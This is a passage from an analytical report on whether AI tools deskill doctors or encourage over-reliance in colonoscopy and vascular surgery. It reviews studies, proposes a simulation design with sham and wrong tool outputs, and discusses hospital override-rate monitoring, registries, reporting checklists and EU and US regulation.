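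Evidence from Japan makes the temporary-habit explanation less convincing. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) studied a hospital that had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms from 2021 to 2023, so AI remained in use alongside ordinary colonoscopy, as in Poland. They analysed 4,712 colonoscopies, half with AI and half without, matched for patients' characteristics. The study included 53 doctors, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Detection without AI did not decline over the three years. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved, and the others showed no significant change.

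As Pedersen and colleagues point out, three years is long enough for doctors to improve with practice, which could mask some harm from AI. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called the result reassuring but noted that the study took place at a single centre, included no beginners and involved the software's developers. It also wrongly states that the fall in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced doctors, when all 19 doctors in that study were highly experienced.

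Another letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), reports that in the Japanese data, doctors without AI found significantly more large adenomas than doctors with AI, and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. But invasive cancers are usually hard to overlook, and the researchers did not randomise patients, so the doctors without AI may have seen more people with cancer.

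### Whether AI can teach

AI could also improve clinicians' skills. A trainee who sees the software mark a flat, pale polyp may recognise the next one without help. Randomised trials show that trainees find more adenomas while the software is on, but not that they learn to find more without it. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a meta-analysis, included no trials that tested trainees afterwards without AI. It warns that constant prompts could stop trainees from learning to scan the bowel systematically.

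*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later unaided performance of three doctors in Kraków who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. All six had to complete at least 500 supervised colonoscopies, and the study covered the first 1,000 that each then did independently without AI. The doctors who trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, against 30.3% for the others. They also found more sessile lesions (12.5% against 7.1%), which are flat and easy to miss.

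Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that these trainees learned from frequent alerts to inspect the bowel more carefully. They did spend about a minute longer on the inspection, although the times were missing for 38% of patients. The comparison covers 6,000 patients but only six trainee doctors, and the researchers did not assign them to their training at random. There are 20 ways to choose three doctors from six, so even if AI training had no effect, a random split would put the three best doctors in the AI group one time in 20, and together in either group one time in 10. The study is a good reason to run a larger, randomised one, but it is weak evidence that training with AI improves doctors' skills.

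AI might teach diagnosis better than detection, because it can give immediate feedback on a doctor's own opinion. A conference abstract from Montreal, *Upskilling of optical diagnosis performance over time with computer assisted diagnosis use* (Oleksiw, Rex and colleagues, 2026), reports improvement in identifying a polyp's type by eye. The data run from January 2021 to July 2025, so ordinary practice could again explain some of the improvement.

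### Vascular trainees and specialists

Keschenau and colleagues in Giessen make the strongest claim about teaching in vascular surgery. They tested the Endoleak Risk Index, which simulates a stent graft inside a patient's aorta, and believe that seeing these simulations can help junior surgeons learn sooner how a graft will behave. Coloured maps show where the graft fails to touch the wall, and cross-sections show where a graft that is too large might fold. In one patient, the simulation drew attention to a tapering neck that the surgeons may have overlooked.

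This is plausible, but it is Keschenau and colleagues' impression, based on their experience and feedback from junior colleagues. Nobody tested whether the juniors later chose better grafts on their own. The team also credits the longer discussions that the simulations prompted, and juniors might learn as much from discussing difficult cases without any software. The team suggests that simulation could also make trainees more confident, but that would help only if their judgement improved too.

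None of the studies of ViTAA's maps, the Endoleak Risk Index, NeurAneuNet, e-CTA or RAPID tested clinicians without the tool after months of regular use, so they provide no evidence on whether vascular specialists lose skill. The colonoscopy results are probably most relevant to finding a clot on an angiogram, which is also a visual search. They are less relevant to deciding whether to repair an aneurysm, where a loss of judgement would be harder to detect because the right answer is often unknown.

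### Agreement without independent judgement

Some lost skills don't matter. Rosenbluth, in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, quotes Robert Wachter of the University of California, San Francisco, as saying that the stethoscope made older ways of examining the heart and lungs obsolete. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, reports that the surgeon Nabil Chehade used to worry that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Over 15 to 20 years, Chehade says, the technology improved until many of those complications no longer required open surgery.

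Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist in London, told Rosenbluth that AI is different because it needs long-term human supervision. An algorithm learns from data collected at one time. Its performance can get worse as patients, scanners and treatments change, and someone has to be able to notice when it does. Clinicians may also keep that ability but stop using it. Allan Tucker of Brunel University told the Science Media Centre that a doctor might find it less risky to agree with an AI than to overrule it and have to defend that decision.

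This affects how to interpret a rise in agreement. Suppose a tool advises surgeons either to repair an aneurysm or to wait, and each surgeon independently accepts or rejects the advice. One group forms their own view first, so they reject 60% of the wrong advice but also 10% of the right advice. The other group mostly defers to the tool, rejecting 10% of the wrong advice and 2% of the right advice.

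| | Surgeons who form their own view | Surgeons who mostly defer |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right for 90% of patients: pairwise agreement | 79% | 95% |
| Tool right for 90% of patients: correct decisions | 87% | 89% |
| Tool right for 70% of patients: pairwise agreement | 73% | 92% |
| Tool right for 70% of patients: correct decisions | 81% | 72% |

While the tool is good, surgeons who defer to it agree with each other much more and make slightly better decisions. But if the tool gets worse, perhaps after a hospital replaces its scanners, they make far more mistakes and still agree 92% of the time. A second opinion would not help them much either, because when the tool is wrong, the chance that at least one of two surgeons rejects its advice is 19% if they defer, compared with 84% if they form their own views.

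## How to test and monitor a tool for over-reliance

When surgeons agree after seeing a tool's advice, that doesn't show whether they checked the advice. To find out, researchers need to know what each surgeon would have decided alone, what the tool advised and whether the advice was right. They can control or record all three in a simulation, but a hospital that already uses the tool has to reconstruct them from its records.

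### A study of surgeons' decisions

Suppose researchers recruit 120 vascular surgeons from several countries and show them the anonymous records and scans of 40 past patients. Pouncey and colleagues recruited 182 surgeons for their aneurysm experiment, so 120 is realistic. A large and varied group makes it less likely that the result reflects the habits of one hospital or the enthusiasm of a few volunteers.

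The 40 patients should cover the whole range of severity. For example, 12 might clearly suit surveillance, 12 might clearly need repair, and 16 might fall in between. Diestro and colleagues chose their stroke patients in a similar way. If they had taken every patient in sequence, most would have had little dead brain tissue, and specialists would have readily agreed on them. But the repair rate in such a study will not match the rate in a clinic unless researchers weight each type of patient by how common it is.

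Researchers should also keep patients in the analysis when the software rejects their scans. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices compares two hypothetical phone-camera devices that detect skin disease using the same diagnostic model. One looks more accurate because it discards more photographs as poor quality, when many of them were just difficult to diagnose.

The researchers then randomly split the surgeons into two groups of 60. Each surgeon judges all 40 patients twice, in sessions at least six weeks apart, with the patients in a new random order each time.

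- In the tool arm, surgeons see the tool's output for half of the patients in the first session and for the other half in the second. For those patients they record a plan, look at the output and record a final plan. For the rest they record one plan without help.
- In the second-look arm, surgeons never see the tool. They record a plan for each patient, look at the same scans again and record a final plan on the same form.

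The random order spreads the effects of tiredness and of lessons from earlier patients evenly across aided and unaided decisions. Swapping the patients between sessions spreads the effects of practice evenly too. The six-week gap, or washout, makes surgeons less likely to repeat an answer from memory. The second-look arm shows how many plans change just because surgeons reconsider them. ViTAA's study could not separate the effect of reconsidering from the effect of its maps.

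Some surgeons may still recognise an unusual patient. Diestro and colleagues left the comparison out of the study's title in their invitations to avoid revealing that patients would reappear. The workload is manageable, since each surgeon would make 80 assessments, compared with 120 over the two rounds of the stroke study.

### Sham and wrong outputs

Surgeons have few chances to over-rely on a tool that is nearly always right, so researchers have to create some. For 18 of the 40 patients, they could show an altered output to half of the surgeons in the tool arm.

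| Patients | Half of the tool arm sees | The other half sees |
|---|---|---|
| 22 of all kinds | Real output | Real output |
| 8 in the grey zone | Real output | Sham output, with the map's colours shuffled |
| 10 with a clear answer | Real output | Wrong output, pointing to the wrong decision |

The sham map tests whether surgeons respond to the information in a map or just to seeing one. Suppose surgeons choose repair in 40% of their decisions about the eight grey-zone patients at first, 43% after a second look, 50% after a sham map and 55% after a real one. Of the 15-point rise with the real map, reconsidering would explain about three points, seeing any map seven, and the map's content only five.

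Researchers can measure over-reliance directly by looking at decisions made with wrong outputs. Each of the 60 surgeons would see five wrong outputs, which makes 300 such decisions. If surgeons' first plans are right 80% of the time, they could abandon a right answer in about 240 of them. In the flow diverter study, the software's first choice was wrong for only one aneurysm. Because chance determines which surgeons see the wrong output, researchers can compare surgeons who judged the same patient with right and wrong advice, so the difference can't be due to some patients being harder than others.

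Five of the wrong outputs should be alarming maps for patients who ought to wait, and five should be reassuring maps for patients who need repair, so that the study measures both kinds of mistake. Each patient's correct plan must also be the same at any plausible score, as it would be for an 88-year-old with severe heart failure and a stable 4.2 cm aneurysm. With a fitter patient, a surgeon who switched to repair might be responding sensibly to what looked like new evidence of a weak wall.

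Nobody should plant a false output in real care, where it could lead to an unnecessary operation or a fatal delay. Even in a simulation, researchers should warn surgeons beforehand that some outputs may be wrong, and tell them afterwards which ones were altered. The warning may make surgeons more careful than usual, so the study could understate over-reliance.

Invented errors may also differ from real ones. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues excluded 19 studies that used a simulated AI ("Wizard of Oz" studies) from their review because a simulated AI lacks a real system's particular limitations. A real aneurysm tool might fail mostly on scans with heavy calcium, and surgeons might learn to distrust it on those scans. The planted errors should therefore copy mistakes the tool has made, in the kinds of patient where it made them.

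### The reference standard and the published data

Before the study starts, someone has to decide which patients clearly need repair. A panel with no ties to the manufacturer could judge perhaps 100 patients, and the researchers would choose the 40 from among them. Panel members should vote separately, without seeing the tool's output, and should not take part in the study as surgeons. Otherwise, measured accuracy could rise because the panel had copied the tool, or because surgeons were marked against their own opinions.

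The panel can leave some patients without a single right answer. Wang and colleagues' lung cancer panel wrote 240 rules about acceptable plans, 101 of which applied only under stated conditions, and recorded where experts could reasonably disagree. An aneurysm panel could do the same for the 16 grey-zone patients. The researchers would then report only how agreement and repair rates for those patients changed.

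The researchers should choose their analysis before collecting any data, because the FDA's draft guidance warns that choosing it afterwards can bias the result. The guidance also warns that confidence intervals will be too narrow if the analysis ignores that some observations are of the same patient. This matters here because the study would produce 9,600 assessments of only 40 patients.

Finally, the researchers should publish each surgeon's first plan, the output the surgeon saw and the final plan for every patient, with names removed. Anyone could then calculate shifts, both reliance shares and pairwise agreement. ViTAA's published totals were not enough to calculate pairwise agreement.

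### What only a trial with patients can show

A simulation can show that surgeons repair more aneurysms after seeing a map, but not whether patients live longer as a result. That requires a trial that counts ruptures, deaths from any cause, repeat procedures and total operations.

To test a tool, a trial has to randomise its use. The two trials that used perfusion scans to select patients for late thrombectomy showed that thrombectomy helped those patients. As Diestro and colleagues point out, the trials did not compare selection by perfusion scans with selection by simpler scans. A planned trial called NO-CTP would make that comparison.

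For aneurysms, surgeons could record a plan for each patient, and the tool could analyse every scan. A computer would then decide at random whether the surgeon saw the result. Withholding an alarming score is defensible while nobody knows whether the score predicts rupture. The researchers would also have to choose a cutoff in advance for which scores count as advice to operate, because ViTAA's maps don't include one.

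If 5% of patients had a rupture within five years without the tool and 3% with it, the trial would need about 1,500 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That total is more than the two large trials of early open repair enrolled between them. Analysing only the patients whose original plan conflicted with the tool could reduce the number, because the tool is unlikely to change the other plans. If conflicts occurred in a fifth of patients and accounted for the whole benefit, the two-point difference overall would be a ten-point difference among those patients. If their rupture rates were 12% without the tool and 2% with it, the trial would need about 200 of them, which would mean recruiting 1,000 people. But few tools are likely to be that good at finding dangerous aneurysms.

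Even a trial can't identify which individual operations were unnecessary, because it can only compare totals. If the group with the tool had 100 more repairs and five fewer ruptures per 1,000 patients, surgeons would have done 20 extra repairs for each rupture prevented. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many patients died from the extra operations, so deaths from any cause matter more than ruptures alone. The trial also needs to last long enough to include later endoleaks and repeat procedures.

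### What a hospital should record

Few hospitals will wait for such a trial before using a tool. To monitor over-reliance in the meantime, a hospital needs five records for each patient:

- the surgeon's decision before seeing the advice
- the advice, including the software version and any failure to produce a result
- the final decision
- the reason for following or overriding the advice
- the outcome, including what happened to patients who did not have surgery.

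Hospitals are most likely to lack the first record, the surgeon's decision before seeing the tool's report, because surgeons normally open the report along with the scan. Without it, the hospital can't tell a surgeon who changed their mind from one who agreed with the tool all along. If recording a first decision for every patient takes too long, the hospital could ask for it from a random fifth of patients.

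If surgeons must give a reason only when they override the tool, the extra work could discourage overrides, as it discouraged corrections in the annotation experiment from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It would be fairer to have surgeons choose from a short list of reasons whether they agree or override. The list should include the patient's preference, because an override for that reason is warranted variation and is not evidence about the tool's accuracy.

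### How to read override rates

The override rate is the share of recommendations that clinicians reject. The table shows four invented hospitals that each receive 1,000 recommendations either to repair or to wait.

| Hospital | Recommendations that were right | Right advice overridden | Wrong advice overridden | Override rate | Right final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 20 | 80 | 10% | 96% |
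| B | 900 | 90 | 10 | 10% | 82% |
| C | 900 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 90% |
| D | 700 | 30 | 240 | 27% | 91% |

Hospitals A and B have the same override rate, but most of the advice that A's surgeons reject is wrong, while B's surgeons seem to reject advice at random. Hospital C's surgeons accept all the advice and still do better than B's. Hospital D has the highest override rate, but its tool is poor and its surgeons are right to reject the advice so often. Setting a target to raise or lower the override rate would therefore be a mistake.

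To tell these hospitals apart, independent reviewers need to judge a random sample of recommendations without knowing what the surgeon decided. The sample must include accepted recommendations as well as overrides, because over-reliance occurs when surgeons accept wrong advice. At hospital B, 90 of the 900 accepted recommendations were wrong, so a random sample of 200 of these would contain about 20 wrong ones.

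A change in the override rate is a reason to investigate. If the rate falls from 20% to 5% over a year, the software may have improved, surgeons may have learned when to trust it, or they may have stopped checking. If the software has not changed and surgeons now accept more of its wrong advice, they have most likely stopped checking. Reviewers can detect this from their sample, provided they use the same standard every year.

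### Registries and tests without the tool

A single vascular unit does too few operations to detect most shifts in its treatment decisions. In the UK registry, 13% of planned aneurysm repairs in 2024 were below the 5.5 cm threshold, and an average unit did about 40 repairs. If a tool raised that share to 20%, the unit would go from about five such repairs a year to eight, which could easily be chance. Across 20 units, the number would rise from about 104 to 160, which would be unlikely to be chance.

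To detect such a change, the registry would have to record which tool each hospital uses and when it started using it. Analysts could then compare hospitals that had adopted a tool with those that had not yet done so over the same months, which would account for national changes such as a new guideline. Early adopters may differ from other hospitals in other ways, as they did in the English stroke study. The comparison is more convincing if treatment changes soon after each hospital's start date and those dates are spread over several years.

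The registry would also need to include patients under surveillance, whom it currently leaves out. If a tool doubled both early repairs and repairs of large aneurysms, the share of repairs done below 5.5 cm would not change.

Any measure of differences between hospitals has to allow for chance. If each hospital does 40 repairs and the national EVAR rate is 62%, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about eight percentage points between hospitals' rates. If the observed standard deviation falls from 15 points to 12 after a tool arrives, subtracting the chance variance leaves a standard deviation of about 13 points before and nine after. The real differences have therefore shrunk by about four points, rather than the three observed.

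Registries can't show whether two surgeons would treat the same patient differently. To test this, hospitals could ask every surgeon to judge the same 20 anonymized cases once a year without the tool. The first round should happen before the hospital introduces the tool. Later rounds should mix old cases with new ones of similar difficulty, and include surgeons from hospitals without the tool for comparison. These tests would show changes in agreement between surgeons and any loss of unaided skill.

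Such tests are too short to judge individuals. A surgeon who gets 16 of 20 patients right one year and 14 the next may have been unlucky. But if 30 surgeons together fell from 480 to 420 right answers out of 600, the hospital should take it seriously. Surgeons are also likely to concentrate harder during a test than in ordinary work, so a good score shows that they can still manage alone but doesn't show whether they still check the tool. The hospital would learn more about their habits from occasional days without the software, like those in the Polish colonoscopy study, as long as patients remain safe.

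### Reporting guidelines

DECIDE-AI, one of two checklists that cover much of what researchers should report about such tools, is for early studies of AI decision support in live care. It focuses on clinical usefulness, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials, and 151 experts contributed to the consensus behind it, according to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*. The checklist has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones, as reproduced in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, a review of how closely studies follow it. One of the AI items covers how often users agreed with the system, why they departed from it and whether it changed their minds.

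CONSORT-AI, a reporting guideline for randomised trials, covers how people interact with the AI, the skills they need and the analysis of errors, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*. The paper also urges researchers to document how clinicians override or act on recommendations. Researchers who follow CONSORT-AI explain how the AI's output contributed to decisions, but they don't have to count the decisions that changed.

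DECIDE-AI therefore comes closest to covering the evidence needed on over-reliance. But it is a reporting standard with no legal force. A manufacturer that never runs such a study has nothing to report, and a study can follow every item while showing that clinicians accept most of the tool's mistakes.

### The law in Europe and the United States

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output correctly, override it, and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the Act calls automation bias. Most software that helps doctors choose a treatment is high-risk, because it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment before sale. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical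 devices.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers what overseers are able to do, but it doesn't require a provider to measure their behaviour. The Act also requires hospitals to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. That minimum is too short to learn whether most patients under surveillance have a rupture, and the logs don't have to include the surgeon's first decision.

In the United States, the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA regulates only some of the AI used in health care as medical devices. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance issued in January, explains which decision support falls outside that definition. Software has to meet four criteria, set out in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript:

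1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It works with medical information about a patient, or with sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a professional's decision without directing it.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendation independently.

Weakness maps, stent graft simulations and clot detectors all fail the first criterion, so they remain devices. A model that predicts rupture from a patient's records might not be regulated as a device if surgeons could review how it reached its prediction. In a similar example from the guidance, the FDA does not intend to regulate software that predicts heart attacks and other cardiovascular events from weight, smoking and blood tests. It would still regulate software that predicts such an event within the next 24 hours, because a professional with so little time is more likely to rely on the software.

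Commentators disagreed about how much the January guidance had loosened the rules. Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) reported that the FDA had removed a discussion of automation bias and urgent decisions. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?* (2026) explained that urgency is now considered under the fourth criterion instead of the third. The transcript supports the second account. The FDA still uses automation bias to explain why professionals must be able to review the basis for a recommendation.

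This approach assumes that professionals who can review the basis for advice will do so. The guidance recommends a plain description of the method, its data and its test results, and mentions that some developers may need to test usability. It doesn't recommend collecting evidence that clinicians reject wrong advice. But in the experiment by Khanna and colleagues, explanations made medical students more likely to follow an AI when it was wrong, so a well-explained tool could satisfy the fourth criterion and still cause over-reliance.

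For software that does count as a device, the FDA's 2025 draft guidance advises manufacturers to consider how well the clinician and the device perform together, not only how the model performs alone. For complex devices, it suggests a clinical study of how users interpreted the output and what they did next. Such a study would produce evidence on changed decisions, but the suggestion is only one example in an appendix to a nonbinding draft. Mondaq reported that the FDA has also withdrawn its older guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software.

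None of these rules requires evidence on changed decisions as a general condition of sale, although regulators could ask for it in a particular case. This could soon change in the US. The FDA's main priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026 include finalising the draft, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). The agency also plans draft guidance on generative AI, which includes language models. In August it asked for comments on how to evaluate such devices before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026).
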